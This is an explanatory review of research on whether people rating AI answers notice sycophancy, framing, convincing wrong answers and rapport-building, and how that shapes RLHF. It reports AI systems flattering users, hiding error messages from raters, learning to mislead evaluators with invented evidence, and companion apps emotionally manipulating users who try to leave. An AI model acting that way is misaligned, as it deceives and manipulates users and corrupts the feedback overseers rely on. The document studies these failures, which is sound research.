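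In the experiment with 801 people, Cheng and colleagues led some participants to believe that another person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although the texts were identical. Those who believed it came from an AI rated its quality about 0.6 points lower out of seven and trusted it less, but it influenced their view of the quarrel just as much. The affirming replies had more effect on people who saw the adviser as objective, which suggests that flattery influences readers most when they don't recognise it.

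All the participants lived in the United States, and each experiment measured the effect of a single reply or conversation. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain called for tests with more diverse participants and a wider range of uses. People who use a chatbot for months might grow tired of its flattery or learn to recognise it.

### Users who do notice

Some users do notice flattery. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT for the second half of 2025. They read the material for recurring themes and used word lists to estimate how common each was.

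Many users recognised flattery by its stock phrases. One complained that every answer to his programming questions began by praising the question. Others compared the praise with what they already knew, since people can usually tell when a compliment overrates their own writing. One user with a start-up tested ChatGPT by proposing weak business ideas, and it supported them all. Another posed as someone else to see whether the verdict would change.

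Users also commonly detected flattery by comparing answers. They gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini, looked the matter up elsewhere, or compared older and newer versions of ChatGPT. Some reworded a question and noticed that the answer followed its slant. Most of the users who noticed flattery had gone looking for evidence. A user who sees only one answer to one question cannot make these comparisons, and neither could the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

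These users are not typical. Noshin and colleagues found the posts by searching for 73 keywords from the academic literature, such as "sycophantic", "flattery" and "praise", so they mostly collected posts by people who had noticed something and wanted to discuss it. The 54,014 people in the collection are less than half a per cent of the forum's 11.2 million members, and Reddit's users are younger and more technically minded than the public. The study shows that ordinary users can detect flattery and how they do it, but it can't show what proportion of them do.

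Its percentages are similarly uncertain, because the keywords included words as general as "letter" and "press", and a word list can't reliably tell praise for sycophancy from praise for something else in the same comment. By this count, about 9.5 per cent of the discussion expressed serious concern about sycophancy and about 10 per cent expressed positive feelings towards it or related behaviour. The people who welcomed it knew what the chatbot was doing and wanted more of it. Some were isolated or recovering from trauma, and a few credited ChatGPT's validation with saving their lives.

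Users who disliked the flattery didn't necessarily report it through ratings. About 8 per cent of the discussion concerned custom instructions, such as telling ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning. One user had learned to skip the compliments. Others moved to a competitor or stopped discussing personal matters with any chatbot. These are sensible responses, but none of them gives the flattering answer a thumbs-down. If the people who mind flattery most also leave, a larger share of the developer's ratings will come from people who enjoy it.

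People can also notice flattery too late for this to affect their rating. One user said they had believed in a project because ChatGPT kept praising it, then lost all motivation when they realised that the praise was indiscriminate.

A survey of students gives another reason to doubt that people who notice flattery reject it. In *How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning*, students who perceived more sycophancy in the AI they studied with also reported weaker control over their own learning, which was associated with greater dependence on the AI. These are correlations, and heavy users may have had more opportunity to notice the flattery, but noticing it evidently didn't drive these students away.

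### What a warning does to the rating

If users overlook flattery because nobody has told them to expect it, a warning should help. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,610 people in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, again using an eight-turn conversation about a real conflict. This time, every participant talked to the affirming chatbot, and only the banner above the chat differed. One group saw no banner, and another read that the chatbot was an AI. A third group also read that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the last group saw this warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

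Telling people only that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. Both warnings about sycophancy slightly lowered participants' trust in the chatbot, how objective they thought it was, and how inclined they were to use it again. Only the longest warning lowered the rated quality of the replies, by 0.14 standard deviations. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, a person who saw that warning would give a lower rating than a person who saw no banner about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect.

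None of the warning banners reliably changed how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues had set 0.15 standard deviations in advance as the smallest effect that would matter. For feelings of being in the right, their results don't rule out a benefit slightly larger than that, but a large one is very unlikely. The warnings also left participants feeling just as understood and cared for. The researchers suggest that flattery may work through this feeling, which warnings that appeal to reason don't change.

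They conclude that warnings may give users a false sense of protection. But developers train on the ratings, so a warning that lowers the ratings of flattering answers could improve the training data even if raters still feel vindicated. The size of the effect is one obstacle to this. Another is that participants may have marked the chatbot down because of the criticism in the banner, without recognising flattery in anything they read. No group saw the warning above an honest chatbot, so the results can't show whether the warning would have lowered its ratings too.

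If a warning about flattery makes raters mark down flattering and honest answers equally, it is of little use for paired comparisons, because the deductions cancel out. The warning would have to help raters tell the two apart.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested several ways of alerting people to manipulative patterns in conversations with an AI, including explaining the tactics in advance and making people stop to think. None detectably raised participants' awareness of the patterns. A warning given at the moment of the manipulation did make people comply less often, though they were no more likely to flag the manipulation or report having noticed it. Participants who trusted AI more reported less awareness, but the researchers measured trust after the conversation, which could have affected that trust.

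*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for politics. Some participants read a general warning before talking with a model that was trying to change their beliefs, and the warning gave them some protection. In one of the paper's studies, researchers also told a group about the model's specific motives. The studies measured changes in belief, not ratings of the model's answers. Ibrahim and colleagues offer a plausible reason why flattery might be harder to resist. A false political claim concerns the outside world, and a warned reader can consider it with detachment, whereas flattery concerns the reader's self-image.

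### Whether an onlooker does better

An annotator who reads a stranger's conversation has no such stake in the praise. In *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery* (2002), Roos Vonk attributed the success of flattery to the target's wish to believe it. An observer who isn't being complimented has less reason to believe the flattery, so he is more likely to question the flatterer's sincerity and judges him less favourably than the target does. This lack of a stake is a better reason to trust annotators to judge flattery than their knowledge that they are rating. It applies even to an annotator who is tired or in a hurry, because she needs no extra effort to be unmoved by praise for someone else.

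Watching someone else be flattered can also distort judgment. Chan and Sengupta, in *Observing flattery*, studied people who see another person receive a seemingly sincere compliment. On reflection, these observers may think well of the flatterer, but they also spontaneously compare themselves with the person praised, which can count against the flatterer. An annotator might therefore mark down praise that the user had earned. Annotators often can't check whether praise was earned, so their dislike of it may be as poorly informed as the user's enjoyment.

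Annotators may also lose much of the onlooker's advantage if the developer tells them to judge an answer as the user would. The developer has good reason to do so, because it wants a model that serves the user, and a brisk list of options might look efficient to an annotator but feel cold to someone whose father has just died. But users often want to hear that they were right, and annotators who follow the instruction have to imagine wanting the same thing.

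Cheng and colleagues' experiments with imagined dilemmas come close to testing this. Participants were paid ($2.50 for a 12-minute survey in the first experiment) to read about someone else's quarrel and answer from that person's point of view. They rated the affirming replies 9 and 15 per cent higher in quality, a preference at least as large as that of people discussing their own conflicts, so having no personal stake did not protect them. However, they had no guidelines against flattery and saw only one reply each, while an annotator would usually see two.

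The instruction to predict the user's preference can also prevent an annotator from acting on what she notices. She may see that an answer flatters the user but choose it because she correctly judges that he would enjoy it. By following her instructions, she then trains the reward model to treat flattery as helpful. Imagining herself as the user gives her his reasons for liking the flattery, but not the facts about the quarrel that might have led him to doubt it, such as what he left out of his account or how the other person tells the story.

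A developer could avoid part of this loss by asking annotators separately whether the user would like the answer and whether he deserved the praise in it. Annotators could then record that an answer was pleasant but its praise was undeserved, which they can't do by only choosing between two answers. None of these experiments gave the same replies to onlookers and to people imagining themselves as the user, so the loss caused by the instruction remains unmeasured.

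## Whether raters and users see through framing and convincing wrong answers

An annotator has no stake when an answer praises a stranger, but this detachment does little to protect her from framing. Framing here means a choice of emphasis, order, confidence or omission that changes a reader's judgement without changing the facts.

Suppose a user asks whether to replace an old boiler that keeps losing pressure. The fault may be a cheap part, and an engineer could check in half an hour. A model can still make replacement look like the obvious choice, even if every sentence in its answer is true. It can sound sure by dropping words such as "may" and "often", thorough by writing at length, and expert by using phrases like "heat exchanger degradation". It can number its reasons so that they seem complete. It can also describe how efficient new boilers are and leave out what they cost.

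*Machine Bullshit* (2025) takes its title from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for statements made without regard to whether they are true. The paper sorts such language into four forms: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. In tests that included 2,400 scenarios covering 100 AI assistants, RLHF made models significantly more indifferent to truth. Prompting a model to reason step by step increased empty rhetoric and paltering in particular. These results concern what models write, and readers might still see through it.

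A careful reader has a fair chance of spotting most of these devices if she has time and some idea of what to look for. She can see padding and jargon on the page and look up a suspicious statistic, and anyone who has bought a boiler will notice that the price is missing. But some omissions leave no sign in the text, however carefully she reads it.

### Omissions that no reader can catch

Chatbots now search the web, run programs and edit files, and the person rating the result often sees only the model's account of that work. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what happens when people rate behaviour they can only partly observe. In their main example, an assistant installs software by typing commands. It can add an instruction that discards error messages, so a rater who sees no error cannot tell whether there was one.

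Lang and colleagues assume that the rater estimates how well things went from what she saw. If G(s) is the true value of a course of events s, and B(s | o) is how probable she thinks s is after observing o, her estimate is

G_obs = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

Suppose a working installation is worth 10 and a failed one nothing, and a rater who sees no error message thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the installation worked. She gives 0 to an assistant that fails and shows the error, and 8 to one that fails and discards it. Lang and colleagues call all 8 of those points overestimation error. The rater's comparisons follow the usual formula for paired comparisons, but with her estimates in place of the true values, so training favours the assistant that discards the error.

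The rater could respond by distrusting every clean log. This would remove the reward for hiding errors, but she would underrate assistants whose installations really had worked, and training would favour assistants that reassured her in undesirable ways, such as by filling the screen with needless detail. Lang and colleagues call such reassurance overjustification, and they call hiding failures deceptive inflation. They prove that, when events fully determine what the rater sees, any model that this training leads away from the best behaviour will show at least one of the two. Even a rater who fully understands the tactic therefore can't rate accurately, because she lacks information about the particular installation.

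Users and annotators are equally vulnerable to misleading answers. Lang and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down without seeing the web pages that the model read. The simulated users who rewarded a false booking confirmation had the same problem. An annotator who reads the transcript afterwards sees no more than the user did, unless the developer also gives her the model's logs, which can run to thousands of lines. A developer who knew exactly what raters saw and believed could correct for some of the error, but Lang and colleagues show that in realistic cases several sets of values may fit the same ratings, and the ratings alone can't determine which set is right.

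### Whether raters discount padding and jargon

Paid raters can do quite well when the framing is visible. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared people with preference models on five features of AI answers: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, producing two versions that differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority decided.

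For four of the features, the raters were crowdworkers in Britain and the United States who had passed a qualifying test for AI tasks. Each judged at most three pairs per feature and had to justify each choice in writing. They were paid $1 per pair, which took three or four minutes. For vagueness, which was tested with questions about research on language processing, the researchers rated the pairs themselves. They knew what they were studying, so their rejection of vague answers is weak evidence of how other raters would judge.

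The crowdworkers chose the padded answer in 33.7 per cent of pairs, while four reward models chose it in 60.1 per cent on average. For the answer heavy with jargon, the figures were 20.9 and 47.5 per cent. The reward models preferred the version with a list 89.5 per cent of the time, and people preferred it about as often. This may not be a mistake, since a list is often easier to use. People chose the answer that agreed more with the user about half the time, whereas three commercial models acting as judges chose it in about 75 to 85 per cent of cases.

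These raters had an easier job than most annotators because the two answers were nearly identical, which made the padding or jargon stand out, and the instructions told them to pay close attention to content and formatting. Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked at 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train the reward models. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4 per cent of the time, and when only one had a list, they chose it 65.5 per cent of the time. In ordinary data, answers with jargon may often be better for other reasons, so the 54.4 per cent figure doesn't prove that jargon misled anyone. But it suggests that people who reject jargon when it is the only difference may accept it when the answers differ in many other ways.

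A reward model can then turn a mild tendency into a strong one. Across the five features, the correlation between a feature and people's choices was −0.12, while the correlation with a reward model's choices was +0.36. The people who rated the test pairs had not supplied the reward models' training data, so this doesn't directly measure how much of their dislike of these features was lost in training. Still, it means a developer can employ raters who dislike padding and end up training the chatbot on a score that favours it.

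Bharadwaj and colleagues partly corrected the reward models' preference for padded, vague or jargon-filled answers by adding training pairs in which such answers were always marked as worse. The models then chose the jargon-filled answer in just over 23 per cent of pairs, close to the human figure, and the padded answer in 45.2 per cent, with little loss of quality on a standard test. This method requires producing examples of each flaw on demand, and a misleading selection of facts is much harder to generate and label than a long-winded sentence.

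### Convincing wrong answers

Training may teach a model to win approval for wrong answers. This is a more serious worry than padding, which is annoying but can leave an answer correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the main test of this on recruited evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*.

The researchers used two tasks for which they could establish the right answer independently. In the first, from the QuALITY dataset, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, from the APPS dataset, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed all of the dataset's tests for that problem, and there were 34 tests per problem on average. The researchers first trained each model to imitate good examples, then trained it further with RLHF.

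For the passages, they ran the RLHF stage twice, with different reward models. One learned from people's judgements of answers and arguments in an earlier study, and the other from volunteers' votes on Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they used a crude rule that imitated how people check programs. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the rule rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with people's, nearly as high as the 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

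Wen and colleagues hired 45 people through Upwork to judge answers about passages and kept 35, dropping those who were too inaccurate, especially any who simply agreed with the model. Most of the 35 described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. The 10 program evaluators, kept from 20 hired, were students of computer science or electronic engineering with Python experience. Everyone practised first and earned more for correct verdicts. Evaluators had 3 minutes to judge an answer, with the passage in front of them, and 10 minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. They did not know whether the model had produced an output before or after RLHF.

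The table shows how often they accepted a wrong answer as correct.

| Task and source of reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Rise in percentage points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, earlier human judgements | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 | 59% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 | 50% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 | 62% |

The increases of 24.1% and 18.3% in the paper's summary are in percentage points. In relative terms, false approvals rose by half or more. Evaluators' overall approval rate rose by between 6 and 14 points, although the models were hardly more accurate than before.

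An evaluator who guessed would accept about half of the wrong answers, so on the passages evaluators started out only slightly better than guessing and ended up clearly worse. The time limit must explain part of this. An average passage has about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read, and the evaluators had three minutes. They used all of it both before and after RLHF. On the programs, they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after RLHF than before, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. Between 71 and 90 per cent of evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more mistakes after RLHF, so a few gullible individuals don't explain it either.

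The evaluators' written comments help explain what changed. The earlier model often made its errors obvious, for example by defending one answer and then concluding in favour of the other. After RLHF, its arguments stayed consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. In other cases, the model quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong choice, so an evaluator who checked the quotation would have found it in the text.

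The later programs contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first. They were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied more on running their own tests, and many wrong programs passed all of them. In one example, the evaluator rejected the earlier program, which passed 58.3 per cent of the official tests, and accepted the later one, which passed only 26.8 per cent.

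For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for correct answers. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. On questions about passages, the models' explanations were often unconvincing, and evaluators tended to choose "unsure".

In most respects, these evaluators resembled contracted annotators. They were third parties who knew they were judging, had passed a screening test, and had a financial incentive to be right. They still approved more wrong answers after RLHF. However, they judged one answer at a time, without a second answer for comparison or guidelines on what to distrust. The study also had no group of ordinary users to compare them with.

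### The dispute over the experiment

Wen and colleagues presented their result as an accidental product of ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. While trying to build on the experiment, they noticed that the trained model answered about 98 per cent of the questions with the same letter, A or B, and went through the code.

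Chandna and colleagues found that neither reward model for the passage task was given the passage. Each received only the question, the two answers and the argument, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model in training received only part of the passage, because the code cut each one to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. They estimate that this left too little to answer the question in 86 to 88 per cent of cases. When the model couldn't find the right answer and wasn't rewarded for finding it, it could improve its score only by arguing better. The programming task had a milder version of the fault, with roughly a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

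Chandna and colleagues then reran the passage task with the Chatbot Arena reward. They used full passages and a newer model that could handle them, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose to more than 70 per cent, whereas it had stayed at about 50 in the original. When they cut the passages again while keeping the newer model and new prompts, the model learned little beyond guessing, but the original pattern of reward rising as accuracy fell did not return. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result, which seems to depend on details of the model or the prompts as well.

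Wen and colleagues replied that the flawed rewards were part of the design. They said they had never told a model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so, and that withholding the passage imitated real judges, who cannot check a long text in a few minutes. They added that cutting long inputs is common in training software. The reply reasonably defends the experiment as a simulation of weak supervision, but the paper had described its training as standard without mentioning the missing passages, which a reader would need to know about to judge that claim.

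The critique weakens the claim about how such models arise much more than the claim about how people respond to them. Chandna and colleagues tested no human evaluators. The people in the original study had the passages, yet they still accepted more wrong answers from a model that had learned to satisfy a reward model without them, so the persuasion carried over to better-informed judges. That finding stands until someone repeats the human evaluation, though the size of the effect may reflect this unusual training more than the behavior of any commercial chatbot. The programming result is more secure, because Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if the faults explained most of it. However, it rests on only ten evaluators, and Chandna and colleagues did not rerun it.

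They also accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products whose developers trained on users' feedback. (Carroll worked on the experiment with the simulated booking assistant.) They doubt whether the same happens to any great extent with annotators' feedback under normal conditions. Fluri has since argued with Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), that many studies of human-like misbehaviour in models are too weak a basis for critical safety decisions.

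### What expertise adds

Wen and colleagues did not compare more and less skilled evaluators, so their experiment does not show whether hiring better ones would solve the problem. Research on people who judge deception for a living suggests that there is no general skill to hire for. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined studies with more than 24,000 judges, who had to tell lies from truths without special aids or training. They were right 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50. They recognised 61 per cent of true statements but only 47 per cent of lies, because they tended to believe people. Professionals such as police officers did no better than anyone else.

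This carries over to chatbots only in part. Most of the judges watched or listened to a stranger and couldn't check the story, so they had to rely on the stranger's manner and how plausible the story sounded. A chatbot has no manner to read, and an annotator can look things up. The bias towards belief probably carries over, and it may affect users more than annotators, since Bond and DePaulo also found that people tend to regard the people they talk with as honest.

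Experts can be swayed by framing even in their own field. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, asked physicians, patients and students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some read how many patients would survive each treatment, and others read the same information as how many would die. Surgery, which carries an immediate risk of death, was considerably less attractive to those who read about deaths, and the physicians were as susceptible to the framing as the patients.

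Knowing about framing doesn't seem to help much either. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, gave professional philosophers moral dilemmas in different wordings and orders. The wording and order swayed the philosophers as much as they swayed other academics, and this was true even of philosophers who said they were familiar with this kind of effect. Making them pause to think of other ways to describe the case did not reduce the effect.

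Both experiments used questions with no single correct answer, where a reader has little to go on besides the description. An annotator comparing two answers has some protection against framing, because if one gives survival rates and the other death rates, she can see that the figures match. She loses that protection when both answers are slanted the same way.

Expertise helps most when it consists of knowing the facts. A pharmacist who reads an answer about ibuprofen will notice if it leaves out blood thinners because she knows pharmacy, even if she has no talent for spotting deception. She loses this advantage outside her subject, and she can't know whether the user takes blood thinners if he didn't mention it.

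### What users find out, and when

A user can tell when a confident answer solves a slightly different problem from his own. His weakness is that he often knows little about the subject, which is why he asked.

More importantly, the user may learn the outcome. He runs the program on his real data, which may include the unusual cases that Wen and colleagues' evaluators failed to test, or he tries to open the software that the assistant claims to have installed. The results make up for some of what he could not see while the model was working, and an annotator cannot get the same information by reading, however carefully.

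People seem to catch most lies from outside evidence. Park, Levine and colleagues (2002), in *How People Really Detect Lies*, asked students to recall a lie they had discovered. The students had most often relied on what other people told them or on physical evidence, and discovery often took days, weeks, months or longer.

Users usually rate an answer before they know how it turned out. If a program crashes at once, the user can still press thumbs-down while the chat is open. But someone who asks for a recipe learns the result that evening, when he has probably closed the chat, and advice about a tax return may prove wrong a year later. A patient who follows bad advice about a harmless cold will recover anyway and may credit the chatbot. When a product shows two answers side by side and asks which is better, the user has to choose before trying either. Until he knows the outcome, he judges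 the answer by reading it, as an annotator does, but usually with less practice and no guidelines. A developer could ask for the rating later, but a heart or a thumbs-up normally reflects how the answer looked when it arrived.

Even when users learn of a mistake in time, the data may not show it. They may fix the program themselves and say nothing, or blame their own instructions. If they return to the chat with the error message, the developer can learn from what they write. But a system that counts further messages as approval will record the faulty program as a success, while a program that worked the first time might have ended the conversation, leaving no further messages to count.

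## Whether raters and users recognise rapport-building

People also keep messaging a chatbot because they have grown fond of it, whether or not its answers work. Rapport-building here means creating warmth, familiarity or attachment that raises approval regardless of answer quality. Unlike flattery, it needn't involve praising users or taking their side. A chatbot can build rapport by joking with users, confiding in them or seeming pleased that they have come back.

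Ordinary courtesy differs from rapport-building because a polite phrase that appears in every answer gives none of them an advantage. Empathy that makes an answer more helpful is also different. If a man asks how to close his late father's bank account, a reply that acknowledges his loss, gives him the one urgent step and leaves the rest for later is better because it takes his state into account. If the chatbot claims to know grief from experience, that only makes the reply more likeable. Sometimes, though, a user wants only comfort, and then nobody can separate the answer's warmth from its quality just by reading it.

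### What an excerpt leaves out

A chatbot might tell a user that it has been looking forward to hearing about his job interview. An annotator who sees only this exchange would probably find the remark friendly and sensible. She doesn't know that he has talked to the chatbot every night for two months, or that it greets him like this each time. A guideline against claiming feelings would rule out "looking forward" but not remembering the interview, which may be useful to him.

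The user has seen the whole history, but he can't compare his opinion of an answer with what he would have thought of the same answer from an unfamiliar chatbot. He may also misjudge why the chatbot seems familiar. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), people talked to versions of a model that differed in how much they sought a relationship. Even among participants whose version had no access to their earlier chats, those with a relationship-seeking version rated it 13 points more personalised on a 100-point scale.

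The effect of rapport on training depends on the kind of feedback. A user's fondness for the chatbot largely cancels out when he compares two of its answers, but when he taps a heart on a single answer, his fondness raises that answer's score even if it contains a mistake. Fondness also inflates return visits when they are used as feedback.

### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking model

Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait or subtract to weaken it. Their vector controlled displays of personality, humour and emotion, claims of lived experience, self-disclosure, and signs of personal interest in the user. They applied it at different strengths to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, to make five versions ranging from cold and formal to very warm.

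They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults, a sample representative of the census, to one version of the model each. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. After each conversation, they rated it from 0 to 100 on several qualities.

Averaged over the month, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the cold ones. Their ratings of helpfulness differed by only 0.2 points, with a margin of error of about two points. Participants could evidently like a chatbot more without finding its answers more useful, at least when the researchers asked about the two separately. This fits the flattery experiments, in which a friendlier tone had no detectable effect on the rated quality of a single reply. Products that offer only a single heart or thumbs-up don't collect separate ratings of likeability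 and usefulness.

Kirk and colleagues found that warmth won less approval as a relationship developed. In the first session, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because participants had tired a little of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more. The researchers conclude that the short-term preferences developers usually train on overestimate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking behaviour. This is a problem when annotators rate a conversation as soon as it ends, because they encounter the warmth when it is most appealing.

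Meanwhile, attachment grew. Each week, participants reported how sad they felt when their conversations ended. Those using relationship-seeking versions were 6 points sadder on average, and the difference widened over the month. Much of the rise came in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access. Participants also felt less understood as the weeks passed, and this decline was steeper with the relationship-seeking versions. By the end, people who had used these versions were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the relationship-seeking versions made no detectable difference to interest in companionship a month later.

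A developer who looked only at ratings would therefore see the advantage of warmth shrink over time, even though it might be growing in return visits. The trial could not test return visits directly because participants had agreed to talk every weekday. At the end, participants could stay longer to say goodbye, and 44 per cent did. But people with relationship-seeking versions were no more likely to do so than people with cold ones, so this measure gives little support to the idea that warmth's advantage grows in return visits.

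Users reacted against rapport-building when it was obvious. They found the warmest version less appealing than a moderately warm one, perhaps because so much emotion seemed strange in a machine. But the moderate version, which they liked best, also produced the most attachment. If developers train on approval, they will probably end up near that level. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had risen. On their scale, where 1 is the warmest version and participants preferred 0.5, the median 2025 model scored about 0.28.

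### Staying longer without liking it more

Developers may also treat time spent with a chatbot as approval. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, March 2025 version) describes a four-week trial in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI studied heavier and lighter use among 981 people. They randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT in text, in a neutral voice, or in an engaging voice that was more emotionally expressive. They also assigned them to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics, and asked them to talk to the chatbot for at least five minutes a day.

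Participants averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one. Most of the increase over text came from having a voice at all, and the more expressive manner added about half a minute. For the same amount of use, people with the engaging voice were less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who used text, which is evidence that a warmer manner doesn't always create dependence.

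People who used the chatbot for longer each day, whichever version they used, ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less. Fang and colleagues did not assign how long people used it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. Either way, a system that counts minutes of use as approval gives the most weight to the people whose use looks least healthy.

Companion apps provide a more direct test, because some make emotional appeals to users who try to leave. For the Harvard Business School working paper *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user in short chats with six apps, then sent a goodbye. Across 1,000 chats with five of the apps, including Replika and Character.ai, 37 per cent of the goodbyes drew an emotionally manipulative reply. The rate ranged from 13.5 per cent for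 Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, gave no manipulative replies in 200 chats.

The researchers then tested replies from the apps on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and sent a goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate survey, 1,137 people read a goodbye and one of the replies, imagined using the app, and said how likely they would be to stop using it.

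| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral or friendly farewell | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids him to go | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Complains that it never got an answer | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Protests that he is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 47.9 |
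| Pleads that it exists only for him | 0.93 | 70.0 |

De Freitas and colleagues found that all five manipulative replies kept people talking, but the additional messages were associated with curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. They also read 250 of the conversations in which people had sent at least one more message. In about three-quarters of these, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43 per cent they were being polite to the chatbot. A developer who counts further messages as approval would mistake many annoyed or polite replies for satisfaction.

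Survey readers rated every manipulative reply as more manipulative than the neutral one, even though they saw only two messages, so an annotator with a short excerpt could probably recognise these tactics too. But readers did not always hold a tactic against the app. The hint about one more thing kept users talking longest, and although readers considered it manipulative, they were no more inclined to stop using the app than readers of the neutral farewell. They did hold the needy and coercive replies against the app, but those replies were less effective at keeping users in the chat.

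The hint has an unfair advantage in this comparison, because the user has to reply to find out what it refers to. It also seems to depend little on rapport. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. The researchers suggest that appeals to guilt might work better on users who have been attached to a chatbot for longer, but none of their experiments lasted long enough to test this.

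### What warmth does to accuracy

Rapport-building would matter less if a warm model differed from a cold one only in tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether training a model to be warmer also changes its answers. They had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 chatbot replies from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style, instructing it to preserve their meaning and accuracy. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o itself, on the rewritten conversations and compared each with its original.

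The tests covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. On average, the warm models were wrong 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals, whose error rates ranged from 4 to 35 per cent. (The paper's summary gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, well above this average.) When a question also mentioned that the user was sad, the gap grew to 11.9 points. When the user stated a false belief, the warm models were wrong 11 points more often than the originals.

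Further training of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models scored nearly as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Warmth therefore seems to have changed what the models told users more than their underlying knowledge, and a developer who ran only the standard tests could miss the problem.

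The warm style included validating language as well as friendliness, so the training may have taught some sycophancy directly. This makes it harder to explain why errors also rose on plain questions, where the user had stated no belief to agree with. Ibrahim and colleagues also caution that commercial developers may use more sophisticated training. They suggest that human raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness when the models were first trained, but they did not test this, and nobody in the experiment chose between warm and accurate answers.

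Annotators may find it easier to catch errors in a warm reply than to notice the warmth that causes them. If a sympathetic reply gets a drug dose wrong, an annotator who checks the dose can mark the reply down without judging whether it builds rapport. A user who is sad and trusts the chatbot is less likely to check, and is also the most likely to receive a wrong answer.

### Whether experts judge warmth better

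Checking facts does not help raters judge warmth itself. The nearest evidence comes from *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), a study of 200 text conversations in which one side described a personal difficulty and the other offered support. Three communication experts, a varying number of crowdworkers and three language models answered the same questions about each reply, such as whether it validated the person's emotions. The 21 questions came from four rating schemes, some existing and some new.

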